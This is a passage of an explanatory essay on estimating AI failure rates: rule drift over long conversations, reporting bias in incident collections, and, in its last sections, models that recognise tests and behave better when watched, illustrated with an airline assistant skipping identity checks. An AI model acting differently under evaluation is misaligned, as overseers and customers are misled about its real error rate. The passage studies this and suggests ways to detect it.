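A tester can measure some of these faults within a single conversation by giving the assistant a rule at the start and checking whether it still follows it many turns later. If the assistant has a 0.5 percent chance of dropping the rule at each turn, a ten-turn test will catch the fault only about 5 percent of the time, but the assistant will drop the rule in about 63 percent of 200-turn conversations. The chance may also change during the conversation. Pan and colleagues cite a study of conversations under adversarial pressure in which abrupt shifts in meaning sharply raised the risk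 that a model would contradict itself.

There is no agreed test for changes over months of work. Such changes are hard to test because the user learns to phrase requests differently and to catch familiar errors, and the developer may update the model. Eighty sessions with the same person are also closer to one trial than to eighty independent ones, so a study would need many long collaborations to estimate a rate. Until there is such a study, the airline can keep this risk on its list but has no basis for estimating its rate.

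### Why incident collections give no rates

Companies often fill in the frequency column from collections of published incidents. These include the Air Canada case and a report for the Australian government in which the consultancy Deloitte cited references that did not exist. Such cases suggest causes to look for, but they give no failure rate without the exposure. The number of reports also depends on how many of the failures people report:

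reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

Uneven reporting can distort a ranking of failures by frequency. Suppose 1,000 chatbot answers contain invented quotations and 1,000 job applicants lose an interview because of their names. If people report 10 percent of the quotations but only 0.1 percent of the lost interviews, the collection will contain 100 cases of the first failure and one of the second. A reader can easily check whether a quotation is real, but an applicant cannot see what would have happened under another name.

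Pan and colleagues argue that the field now needs better records more than another taxonomy. They want a shared database that links each failure to the amount of use, the software version, the tools and the repair. Researchers at Princeton University point to aviation, where anonymous reporting has made flying much safer. Similar reporting for AI would help engineers find the causes of failures, but they could calculate failure rates only if companies also reported how much their systems were used.

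Companies may resist sharing these figures because they are commercially sensitive. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people and lists sharing information about incidents as an area for future work. The airline does not have to wait for that work, because it already knows how many refund requests its own assistant handles.

### Models that recognise tests

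Models can sometimes distinguish a test from ordinary use. This can undermine any test of behaviour, because a model that behaves better when it detects a test may pass when it should fail.

Suppose the airline's assistant skips the identity check on 2 percent of real requests. It recognises 80 percent of the test requests as tests and always checks identity on those. Then:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − share recognised) = 2% × 0.2 = 0.4%

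The assistant should almost never pass the airline's release test, but it now has a 63 percent chance of passing by making four or fewer errors in 1,000 requests. If the airline tested 10,000 requests against the same 1 percent standard, the assistant would pass nearly every time, because the larger test would only estimate the wrong error rate more precisely.

Comparisons between versions have the same weakness. If the old version recognised half of the test requests and the new one recognises 80 percent, the measured failure rate will fall from 1 percent to 0.4 percent, although customers are no safer. Kaplan's drift test can cancel out a judge model's constant bias, but not a change in how many test requests the tested model recognises.

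Tests of knowledge are less exposed, because recognising a test does not supply a missing fact. A model could still decline more questions than usual, or deliberately do badly. Keeping the questions secret does not solve the problem either. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that uses hidden test data, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. A model can still recognise the style of a question it has never seen. (NIST also warned against reading too much into the early scores, because the programme starts with few tasks.)

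Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This gives only a minimum count of the times it recognised a test, since it may do so without writing that down. Testers can check more directly by comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in service. The airline could take 1,000 requests the assistant has already handled, remove personal details, and rerun them as a test on the same version. If staff find that it skipped the identity check 20 times in service and 4 times in the replay, something about the test changed its behaviour.

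One explanation would be that the assistant recognized the test, but removing the personal details might also have made the requests easier. The airline would have to run the replay on a copy of its booking system so that the assistant did not pay the refunds again, and any flaw in the copy could reveal the test to the assistant.
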